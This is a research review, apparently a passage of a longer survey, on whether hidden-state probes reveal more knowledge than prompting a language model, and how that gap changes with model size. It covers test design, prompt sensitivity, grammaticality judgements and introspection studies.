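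Holding out entities guards against a similar shortcut in tests of factual knowledge. If Volvo is usually the right answer in the training questions, a probe may learn to classify any answer that mentions Volvo as correct. The minimum is to keep all the answers to a question on the same side of the split, as Tillman and Mossing did with 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from about 6,000 questions. A stricter test keeps all questions about the same entity, such as Volvo, on one side.

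For words, the equivalent is to test the probe only on words absent from its training examples. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists this among the standard controls, along with testing on paraphrases. It used neither in its study of OLMo models and instead held out whole grammatical constructions, which it describes as a stricter test.

### Wording, format and missing answers

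A poor prompt can produce a gap by itself. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Cao and colleagues found a difference of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for the 70B chat version of Llama 2, which scored as low as 9.38%. Two researchers who each tried one prompt could therefore measure very different gaps with the same model and probe.

Some of this variation comes from how answers are marked. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt. On a science exam, they first scored the open models by the probabilities of the answer options, and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether Gemma's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point and the average accuracy was about 90%.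 On mathematics problems, a marking program that recognised equivalent expressions also gave stable results, so stable marking doesn't always require a language model.

Individual answers can change from prompt to prompt even when the average score is stable. When people marked a sample of the responses, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompts. The figure was 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A study of which facts can be recovered by probing but not by prompting therefore still needs several wordings, even if the overall score barely changes.

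Unusable answers cause a different problem. A probe always returns a score, but a prompted model may give an answer that the marking program cannot read, and small models may do so more often. In the example below, each model gets 1,000 questions. The small model gives 600 usable answers, of which 420 are right, and the large one gives 980, of which 784 are right.

| Treatment of unusable answers | Small model: probe, prompt, gap | Large model: probe, prompt, gap |
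|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 80%, 70%, 10 points | 90%, 80%, 10 points |
| Counted as wrong | 80%, 42%, 38 points | 90%, 78.4%, 11.6 points |

Dropping the unusable answers hides a large change in the gap. It also makes the comparison unfair if the probe is still scored on all 1,000 questions, since the 400 to which the small model gave no usable answer may be the hardest. Counting unusable answers as wrong keeps the set of questions the same, but it mixes failures of format with failures of knowledge. Reporting the share of usable answers at each model size lets readers separate the two kinds of failure.

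### Does prompt sensitivity fall with size?

If small models depend more on the exact wording, an arbitrary prompt will usually lower their performance more than that of large models. The gap would then narrow with size, even if it stayed constant with the best prompt for each model.

The broadest evidence comes from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. The study changed details such as capital letters and separators, and measured how much these changes altered the effect of each combination of words in the question on the right answer's score. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 2, the results ranged from 1.268 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B to 1.752 for Mistral 7B, and fell steadily with size within each series. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models were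 less sensitive than their base versions. In most models, the first worked example added to the prompt reduced sensitivity more than later ones did.

These results describe how the model uses the question internally more than how accurate it is. Most of the important word combinations changed their effect substantially even when the final answer stayed the same. The measure tracks how often a model gives the same answer under different prompts, but it is not known how many points of the gap a given drop in the measure corresponds to.

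Studies that measured scores found less regular trends. In Cao and colleagues' results for the Llama 2 chat models, the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 at 7B to 0.156 at 70B, while average performance improved. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. Changing the prompt format moved accuracy by 7.1 points in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 2.6 points in the 32B version, but in Gemma 3 the effect grew with size, from 3.9 points in a smaller model to 5.9 in the 27B one. *Promptception* (2025), which also tested models that take images, found that a 1B model was highly sensitive to the prompt, while the 8B and 38B models were about equally sensitive.

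Results on social cues are also mixed. *SyPS* (2026) measured how strongly such cues in a prompt push a model towards telling users what they want to hear. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive, but sensitivity varied widely among models between 7B and 14B.

Very small models seem more sensitive to the prompt, and sensitivity often decreases as models in the same family get larger, but the decrease is too irregular to assume in advance. A study of the gap has to measure prompt sensitivity at each size.

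Rewording a prompt can also change a probe's result. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of deciding whether a model knows an answer, including a classifier trained on hidden states. For Mistral 7B, the classifier's verdict stayed the same on 81% of questions when the answer options were shuffled, but on only 56% when one worked example was added. Across Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B, the classifier's consistency did not rise steadily with size. Researchers should therefore vary the wording for both probing and prompting.

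### A specification of a fair test

A fair comparison would meet these conditions:

- **Models:** one family at several sizes, either all base or all instruction-tuned. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, should form a separate series, because Qin and colleagues found them more sensitive to prompts than ordinary models.
- **Items:** the same test questions for both methods, with no question or entity in both the training and test sets. Unusable answers count as wrong.
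- **Labels:** the same labelled examples for the probe and the prompt, with results at several numbers of examples.
- **Tuning:** separate questions for choosing the layer and the wording, the same compressed width for every model, and a control score at each size.
- **Metric:** one metric with the same chance level for both methods, with the gap in both points and log odds.

The last step is to test whether the gap changes with size. It is not enough to find a statistically significant gap in the small model and none in the large one, since the two gaps may still be nearly equal. A regression can test the change directly:

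log odds of a right answer = a + b × size + c × method + d × size × method

Here size is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and method is 1 for the probe and 0 for the prompt. The gap at a given size is c + d × size, so a negative d means the gap narrows as models grow. The regression should also include a term for each question, because a hard question tends to be hard for both methods.

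Detecting such a change takes more data than detecting a gap. In the example that opened this section, the gap shrinks by 5 percentage points or grows by 0.31 in log odds. If the four scores were independent, the change would reach twice its standard error with about 940 questions when measured in percentage points and about 1,760 when measured in log odds. Using the same questions throughout should reduce those numbers somewhat. But more questions cannot make up for a shortage of models. In a family with four sizes, the trend is estimated from only four training runs, and a quirk in one run can look like an effect of size.

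## How large is the gap at a given model size?

Gekhman and colleagues made the fullest measurement of the gap, using Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are close enough in size to treat as one size. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method based on the models' outputs. In other studies, the gap ranges from a 38-point lead for probing to a 26-point lead for prompting. Much of this spread depends on which output the researchers compared with the probe and how much the probe could learn from its labels alone.

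### Hidden knowledge of facts

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge as they did for the bus question, by the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which a scoring method puts the right answer higher. They call this share K, and random scores give a K of about 0.5. For a single question, K equals the scoring method's AUROC over the candidate answers, except that a tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages over phrasings of the question, but the study used only one phrasing per question to save computing time.

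An external scoring method uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a margin large enough to rule out chance. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with three external methods: the probability of the answer's text, that probability adjusted for length, and the prompted "True" score, which they call P(True).

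The test questions asked who a person's spouse was, who made a product, which label a musician recorded for, or who wrote a book. These facts are hard to guess and have a single answer. The candidates were the model's first choice and its 1,000 sampled answers, which another language model graded. The sampling produced wrong answers that the model was prone to give, such as BMW for the Volvo bus. For 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the reference answer to the candidates whenever it was not already among them.

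The probe had the highest K in all 12 comparisons (three models and four kinds of fact), and its lead over the best external method was always statistically significant. The average relative lead was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The overall average was 40%, which would put Mistral at about 49% if it is a plain average of the three models. If the best external method had a K of 0.50, a 40% lead would mean a K of 0.70 for the probe.

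P(True) was the best external method in every comparison, and it explains Llama's small gap. Llama's probe had a much larger lead over the two direct readings. Those readings score an answer by how likely the model is to generate its words, so a right answer with unusual wording, such as "Volvo Buses", scores badly. P(True) shows the model the whole answer and asks only whether it is correct. The probe has the same advantage because it reads a hidden state computed after the model has processed the answer. Llama could apparently recognise many right answers that it was unlikely to write, and a different prompt was enough to elicit most of that knowledge.

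### Answers the model never gives

For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

The probe's training makes this result hard to dismiss. Its examples of right answers were mostly the models' first choices, and its wrong answers came from further sampling. A probe that had only learned to recognise answers with high model probability would have ranked a never-sampled answer near the bottom. Marking errors are a more serious worry, since one wrongly marked candidate can change whether a question counts as perfectly ranked. Gekhman and colleagues therefore checked the marking against human judgements and used K, which is less sensitive to single errors, as their main measure.

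When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, a large lead in K produced only a small gain in correct answers. They then repeated the test with the true answer added wherever it was missing.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first choice | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
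| Probe's choice | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice, true answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |

The probe's choices were right 2.5 points more often than the models' first choices. Adding the true answers raised accuracy by a further 8.3 points, but that requires already knowing them. Gemma had the largest lead in K but gained the least accuracy from the probe (1.0 point), while Llama had the smallest lead and gained the most (3.3 points). K counts every pair of answers, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer comes first, so the two measures can give quite different gaps in the same study.

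The 40% also depends on which external methods the study tried. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but a study can test only some. Unlike the probe, none of the three methods tested had learned from labels.

### Gaps on other tasks

An assistant that can use tools has to work out what a request requires. *Structured but Silent* divides this into three yes-or-no judgements: whether the request needs outside information, whether that information needs processing (such as arithmetic or a comparison), and whether the request changes anything (such as making a booking). "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no processing, and it changes nothing. The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests. The prompts contained the definitions and four worked examples.

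On 920 test requests, Llama 3.1 8B had the 26-point gap mentioned earlier, and three other models of about the same size had gaps of 25 to 38 points.

| Model | Probe | Prompted answer | Gap | Probe's lead over text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.78% | 69.46% | 25.3 points | 8.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 68.04% | 26.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.50% | 59.67% | 32.8 points | 6.5 points |
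| Mistral 7B | 92.50% | 54.35% | 38.2 points | 6.5 points |

The scoring makes these gaps larger, because an answer counts as right only if all three judgements are right. When each judgement is scored separately, Llama's gaps are 18.5 points for outside information, 8.5 for processing and 1.2 for changes, an average of 9.4.

A more serious qualification is that a simple classifier (last column), which counts short sequences of words and letters, reached 85.98% after training on the same 1,600 labels, with no language model involved. That is 18 points above Llama's prompted answers, so most of the 26-point gap could come from having the labels. The hidden states did contain some information beyond the wording. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the four probes scored between 58% and 62%, while the best text-only classifier scored 38.6%. (One of these requests gave the number of cables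 listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and then asked for that number. It sounds like a stock check but needs no outside information.) Even so, the probes scored more than 30 points lower on these requests than on the main test.

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) found a smaller gap in a larger and newer model, Qwen3.8 27B. The task was to predict from text alone how strongly a reader had stressed each word of an audiobook, on a three-level scale. A program had computed the correct labels from each word's pitch, loudness and length in the recordings. A linear probe was right on 66.7% of the words. The prompted model was right on 58.6% without worked examples, a gap of 8.1 points, and on 62.0% with 500 examples, a gap of 4.7 points.

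Here too, labels explain part of the probe's score. A lookup table that gives each word its most common label in the training data also reaches 62.0%. The same kind of probe on the model's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, reached 62.9%. Only the remaining 3.8 points of the probe's score come from context. Those points still matter because the text only partly determines which words are stressed. Two people reading the same passage received the same label on only 63.8% of the words, and the best text model of any kind reached 68.8%. Nearly all the text models therefore fell within a narrow range, and a gap of 4.7 points is most of the difference between the lookup table and the best of them.

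A shifted threshold explains almost none of this gap, although it explained about half of the gap in the larger models on the logic puzzles. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis refitted the cut-offs between the three levels on 500 labelled utterances, the model's accuracy rose only from 62.0% to 62.3%. Asking the model which words a reader would make longest and loudest did not help either. They then looked at words that are stressed in some sentences but not in others, and measured how well each method told the two cases apart. The probe had an AUROC of 0.69, the prompted model with 500 examples had 0.63, and the probe on the embedding layer had 0.52. The model's answers therefore contained some information about context, roughly 63% of what the probe found by this measure.

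Unlike those two studies, *Revealing economic facts* covers a wide range of model sizes with both methods. It found that hidden states gave better estimates than the text answers in models from 1B to 70B parameters, particularly for less common statistics. A positive gap therefore also occurs outside the 7B to 9B range, although how large it is varies with the task.

### A result that changed with the baseline

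Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first reported a large gap in favour of hidden states, then revised their paper to conclude nearly the opposite. In the first version, *Correctness Is a Direction*, they took 50 labelled questions and subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. They scored a new answer by how far its hidden state lay along the resulting direction. In five models from 1B to 8B parameters, this method picked the right option far more often than cloze scoring did.

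The revised paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, adds a comparison with the model's choice of a lettered option, which beat the direction in every combination of model and knowledge test. The direction still beat cloze scoring in nearly all of them, so the original comparison largely holds, but it mostly shows that cloze scoring is a poor way to read a model's output. The probability of an answer's text depends on its length and wording as well as on whether it is true, which is also why the direct readings did badly in Gekhman and colleagues' study.

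The revision shows that a probe of this kind is no substitute for a well-chosen multiple-choice prompt, but it does not show that hidden states contain less than the output. In the method as first described, the model processes each option separately, whereas the lettered prompt lets it compare all the options at once. The choice of a letter is also a linear reading of the last hidden state, as the formula for the log odds showed, so a probe on that state with enough labels should be able to at least match it. The direction therefore fell short by 3 to 26 points because of the hidden state it used and the 50 labels it had.

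TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, is the exception in the revised paper. In the first version, a direction fitted to school science questions did not work on TruthfulQA, and in two of the three models the directions for the two tests were almost perpendicular. A possible reason for the exception, then, is that the probe learned from the 50 examples what TruthfulQA in particular counts as truthful, which the model could not learn from a prompt without examples.

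### What hidden states add to a strong reading of the output

Another way to measure the gap is to test how much the hidden states add to everything visible from outside the model. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this for the task of predicting whether an answer the model had already given was wrong. They trained a baseline classifier on the question; the answer, its format and its text; token probabilities; stated confidence; and agreement between repeated samples. A second classifier used the same information plus a score from a probe on the hidden states.

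Both tasks came from computer security. In one, the model had to write the catalogue code for an attack technique or a software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a code that does not exist. The other was a multiple-choice test. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
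| Qwen2.5 7B, codes | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, codes | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

On their own, the hidden states looked strongest on the codes, but they added the least to the baseline there. Whether a code exists depends only on the code, and a classifier given only the codes Qwen wrote already reached 0.9826, which left almost no room for improvement. In the multiple-choice test, the hidden states alone did better than the whole baseline in both models, but combining the two gave only a modest gain because much of their information overlapped.

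The gain also shrank as the baseline improved. Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues let the baseline read the full explanation, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. When they removed the token probabilities and repeated samples from both classifiers, the gain grew, but the combined classifier became less accurate. A large gain can therefore result simply from a weak baseline.

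These figures measure something narrower than the gap between probing and prompting, because the baseline is a trained classifier that has seen many labelled answers and has access to token probabilities and repeated samples. With all of that, not seeing the hidden states makes little difference, at least on these two tasks. The gap between probing and prompting better describes the position of someone who can only read the model's answer, and who may lose much more.

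Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found a similar overlap in a larger set of 14 models. Controlling for the confidence visible in the output removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal. Carmichael could not recover the rest from the output, so about two fifths of the signal was new information.

A probe can also get much of its accuracy from the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using the hidden state just before the model wrote its first word, and compared them with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, topic and expected difficulty. On 784 questions, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. It was 3.0 points more accurate on questions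 about events before the model's training data ended, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions among them. All three differences were within the variation between test splits.

Kazei's result does not show how much the probe would add to the model's output, because the baselines did not use that output. It also does not apply to all small models. On two other sets of factual questions, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points, a difference that Kazei attributes to the model family or its later training. In Gekhman and colleagues' design, a probe cannot do well just by learning which questions are hard, because K only compares answers to the same question. Such a probe would give every answer to a question much the same score, so it could not rank the correct ones first.

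## Does prompting catch up with a model's own probabilities as it grows?

Two studies have directly tested whether the gap changes with model size. Both compare prompted answers with the model's own probabilities, not with a trained probe, so they cannot show whether prompting also catches up with probes of the hidden states. On grammar, prompting is less accurate than the model's probabilities in small models and more accurate in the largest ones. Even in the largest models, the two methods often disagree about which sentence in a pair is correct.

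### The demand gap

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took their question from developmental psychology. A child who fails a test may lack the ability being tested, or may have misunderstood the instructions or forgotten part of them. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would also reduce performance more in small language models than in large ones. They call this reduction the demand gap.

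They tested 13 base models with 1B to 70B parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. Each of the four tasks had one version with few extra demands and one with more.

| Task | Fewer demands | More demands | Does the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer | Yes (p = 0.009) |
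| Solve a trick question | Compare the right answer with the tempting one | Write the answer | Not significantly |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Probability of the word after the passage | Probability of the word after a question about the passage | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Pick the grammatical sentence | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Answer "1" or "2" when asked | Yes (p = 0.046) |

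In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat seems to cost $3 but costs $1.50. The model gets the same question in both versions, so this task compares choosing an answer with writing one. Only the last two tasks compare direct probabilities with prompting. In the grammar task, the direct reading compares the probability of "Rachelle had bought that chair" with that of "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The prompt shows the model both sentences and asks which is more grammatically correct.

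To test whether the gap shrinks, Hu and Frank used the regression described earlier, which predicts the log odds of a right answer from size, method and size × method. They let all the coefficients vary between model families. For the last-word task, they instead predicted the log probability of the right word. The p-values in the table are for the size × method term, which measures how the difference between the methods changes with size. On the trick questions, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer, so they did not show the usual improvement with size, even when they only had to choose an answer.

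The grammar result is the weakest of the three significant ones. Its p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Hu and Frank used only one wording of the prompt. Only two of the models had more than 12 billion parameters, and both were Llama 2 models. (On the digit patterns and the last-word task, the gap also narrowed over the course of one OLMo model's training.)

### When small models answer at chance

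In the Pythia and OLMo families, the grammar gap hardly changed with size, because prompted scores stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing and direct scores changed little. For example, if a family scores 80% by direct probability and 50% by prompt at every size, its gap stays at 1.39 in log odds. Size could still matter, since all the models may be too small to do the prompted task at all. Hu and Frank suggest that the gap could start to shrink at larger sizes.

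The scoring may also have kept these models at 50%. Hu and Frank asked about each pair twice, with the sentences swapped, and marked the two answers separately. A model that always answers "1" then scores 50%, even if the sentences affect the probability it gives "1". Suppose its log odds favour the good sentence by 1 and the first position by 3. The log odds for the good sentence are then 4 when it comes first and −2 when it comes second, so the model gets one answer right and one wrong. Averaging the two values cancels the effect of position and leaves 1, which would count as a right answer.

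The way prompted answers are scored can reverse the gap, as results from Babarytskyi and colleagues show. On their Ukrainian sentence pairs, the 12B base version of Gemma 3 scored 80.1% by direct probability and 84.6% by prompt, with the preference averaged over both orders. But it chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19.2% of the pairs, all correctly. On the other 80.8%, it was right in one order and wrong in the other, so marking the orders separately would give it 19.2% + 40.4% = 59.6%. Direct probability trails prompting by 4.5 points under the first scoring rule and leads it by 20.5 points under the second.

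Babarytskyi and colleagues treat the 84.6% as an artefact of the averaging. However, a model whose answers depended only on position would score about 50% after averaging, so this model's preferences must have depended on the sentences. On most pairs, they were too weak to change whether it answered "A" or "B". The 59.6% is the more realistic score for someone who reads only the answers, but anyone who can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" can average them over the two orders and get the 84.6%.

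### The crossover in larger models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, averaged the preferences over both orders and tested much larger models. They used 21 open models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 1.5B to 405B parameters. The 1,048 English sentence pairs came from BLiMP, a standard grammar benchmark, and from examples in a linguistics journal. The eight prompts ranged from "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" to a question about which sentence the model itself would be more likely to produce.

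Direct probabilities were more accurate than prompting in models below 70B, but prompting was more accurate from 70B up. The study's regression curves can be used to predict accuracy at any model size.

| Model size | Direct probability | Prompted answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 84% | 76% | 8 points |
| 7B | 85% | 83% | 2 points |
| 70B | 85% | 89% | −4 points |
| 405B | 86% | 93% | −7 points |

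Prompting catches up over this range because the prompted score rises by about 17 points, while the direct score rises by only about 2. The two curves cross at 13 to 14 billion parameters. That estimate is rough because Song and colleagues tested only two models between 13B and 70B, both 32B Qwen models.

Size is also confounded with instruction tuning, since five of the eight models with at least 70B parameters were instruction-tuned, while most of the smaller ones were base models. Unlike Hu and Frank's regression, this regression has no terms for model family, and it treats every answer as independent, so its p-value of less than 0.0001 overstates how certain the trend is.

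### Why the crossover moves

White and Arase compared base models of different sizes within three families, which removes the effect of instruction tuning. They asked the model about each sentence separately and counted a pair as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for the good sentence than for the bad one. For a second direct reading, they put a short statement that the following sentence is grammatically acceptable before each sentence.

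| Base model | Direct | Direct, after the statement | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.9% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |

In all three families, the prompted score rose with size while the plain direct score stayed nearly the same. This supports the trend Song and colleagues found, but in Llama and Qwen the prompted score was already higher at 7B to 8B. The question format may explain part of the difference. Showing the model one sentence at a time prevents position bias, and comparing the two probabilities cancels out a general tendency to say "Yes".

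Prompting's lead also depends on how the direct reading is done. When the statement is placed before the sentence being read, the lead in Llama 3.1 falls from 4.6 points to 0.3 at 8B, and from 7.4 to 2.8 at 70B. Much of prompting's apparent lead in the smaller model came from giving the direct reading a sentence with no context.

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) extended the comparison to 101 languages and six model families. Their 121,305 sentence pairs test agreement, for example whether a singular subject takes "acts" or "act". The size trend is clearest in Gemma 3, which they tested from 1B to 27B parameters.

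| Gemma 3 models | Gap at 1B | Gap at 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 languages with the most web text | 47.3 points | 7.0 points |
| Instruction-tuned, same 7 languages | 22.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Instruction-tuned, 36 languages with the least web text | 3.5 points | 4.7 points |

The 1B base model's direct score could not exceed 100%, so a gap of 47.3 points puts its prompted score below 53%, close to guessing. In the languages with the least web text, the gap stayed small because direct scores were also not far above chance, and the models had little knowledge that prompting could fail to elicit. Averaging over all the languages would hide much of the narrowing.

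These results are hard to compare with those for English. Chen and Jumelet found a gap of 26.4 points for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, while White and Arase found a gap of −4.6 points for the same model. Chen and Jumelet showed each pair in only one order, so any preference for a position would move the prompted score towards 50%. Their test also covers many languages that Llama does not officially support.

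Instruction tuning can reverse the gap by making the direct reading worse. In Chen and Jumelet's results, the gap was 1.2 points for the base version of Gemma 4 31B and −6.2 for the tuned version. Tuning lowered the prompted score by 2.1 points and the direct score by 9.5. White and Arase's gap of −29.4 points for the tuned version also comes mostly from a lower direct score. Compared with the base model, its direct score was 18.5 points lower and its prompted score 7.2 points higher. These drops don't show that tuning removed that much grammatical knowledge, because a model trained on conversations may give a sentence a low probability when it is an unlikely thing to say in a chat.

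Prompting had little to catch up with on implied meaning. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested whether models infer "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good". Prompted scores generally rose with size in Flan-T5 but showed no steady trend in Qwen2 between 0.5B and 7B. Prompting already did far better than direct probability in those Qwen2 models, but some of their near-perfect scores came from a version in which the expected answer was always option 1, so a preference for "1" would also produce them. Direct probability is also less suitable for this task than for grammar, because people seldom spell out what they have just implied. A low probability for the second sentence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed the implication.

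### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two methods can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right. Song and colleagues measured the agreement between direct and prompted answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Across models and prompts, kappa was around 0.25. Suppose both methods are right on 85 of 100 pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 74 or 75 pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they agree on about 81, with both right on about 75 and both wrong on about 5. Of the 15 pairs that one method gets wrong, the other gets about 10 right.

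Such differences can come from the kind of sentence tested, as White and Arase's results show. With common words, their base models averaged 93.1% by prompt and 73.3% by direct probability on causative verbs (one can melt ice but not "arrive" a guest). On one kind of sentence with a missing subject, direct probability did better, 95.7% to 75.5%. Combining such cases into an overall score can produce a gap of zero even when large gaps remain in both directions.

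The two methods might still draw on the same knowledge, with random errors in the prompted answers. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's prompted answers are informative about its own probabilities in particular. For each pair of sentences, they measured how strongly the model preferred one sentence over the other, both by direct probability and by prompt. They then correlated the two preferences across 294 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nearly all the models agreed.

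If model A's prompted answers report its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match model B's. But a better match doesn't prove that the answers report A's probabilities, because A is also more similar to itself than to B. Any model trained on similar text would give prompted answers that match A's probabilities fairly well, even without access to them. The comparison therefore needs a B that is almost identical to A. OLMo 2 provides one, because its developers trained the same model several times on the same data in different orders.

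Among the OLMo 2 models, one model's prompted preferences had an average correlation of 0.145 with another model's direct preferences. The correlation with its own direct preferences was 0.011 lower, a difference well within chance. On all 1,048 pairs, the average correlation between different models rose to 0.362, and a model's correlation with itself was 0.001 higher. Across all the models, the correlation was generally higher between more similar models, but no model had an advantage in predicting itself once similarity was controlled for.

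Comparing near-identical models is fair, but it makes it hard to detect whether a model predicts its own probabilities better than the other model's. Suppose two such models' direct preferences have a correlation of 0.95, and one model's prompted preferences have a correlation of 0.25 with its own probabilities. Even if the prompted answers drew only on those probabilities, their correlation with the other model's would be about 0.24, an advantage of only 0.01. Song and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the advantage could be larger. Models chose the next word in nonsense sentences and random word sequences, which were meant to make different models' probabilities less alike. Again, no model predicted itself better than expected.

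The test is also weakest at the sizes where prompting is most accurate. Song and colleagues found no advantage among models with at least 70B parameters either, but none had a near-identical counterpart trained in a different order. The closest comparison was between a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

When prompted to judge a sentence, a large model may draw on grammar books and corrections of learners' mistakes, which its training text probably includes, rather than on how likely it would be to write the sentence. Probabilities read directly from the model are also an imperfect measure of grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) found that the probabilities of the good and bad sentences in a pair are correlated, but less strongly when the sentences differ more in meaning. In less closely matched pairs, a difference in probability is therefore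 more likely to reflect something other than grammar. We can't tell from low agreement between the two methods which one is wrong, and a large model's prompted answers may be the better guide to English grammar while revealing little about its probabilities.

### Introspection in larger models

Other studies report that large models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions such as whether their reply to a given prompt would be an even or odd number. Without special training, they did no better than always guessing the most common reply. After training on 30,000 such questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, trained the same way, predicted its own replies 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o trained on Llama's replies. Song and colleagues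 object that this comparison did not control for how similar the two models are, since GPT-4o and Llama differ in much more than access to Llama's internals.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage without extra training. Models had to predict, for example, a particular word of their own reply before writing it, and on average they did better than other models predicting the same reply (p = 0.021). The same objection applies, because the study did not use near-identical models. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.7% across the four tasks, while Hermes 4 405B had the lowest average, 55.8%.

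*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It suggests that a model predicts itself better than it predicts other models because it can use the abstractions it has learned, and that this doesn't require awareness of its own processing. If so, models could get better at predicting themselves without their prompted grammar judgements becoming reports of their sentence probabilities.

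Results for other internal states are mixed. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models whether a sentence had been generated at a high or low sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting.

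*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a clearer size trend on a different task, in which researchers add a vector to a model's hidden states and test whether the model can report the change. On the harder set of concepts, Gemma 4 models judged the strength of the added vectors with about 85% accuracy at 2B, 90% at 4B and 95% at 26B. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what detecting such vectors means. It added a condition that pushed models towards a concept through the prompt alone. Four open models still often reported that someone had altered their hidden states, even when the instructions explained the difference between prompting and altering hidden states.

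## Does prompting catch up with probes on hidden states as models grow?

Prompted answers usually gain on hidden-state probes as models grow, but they often don't catch up completely. In the most detailed comparison, which used OLMo 2, most of the gain disappears when the prompt includes a few worked examples. The trend also differs between tasks, and in at least one the gap shrinks only because both scores approach 100%.

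### How probe scores change with size

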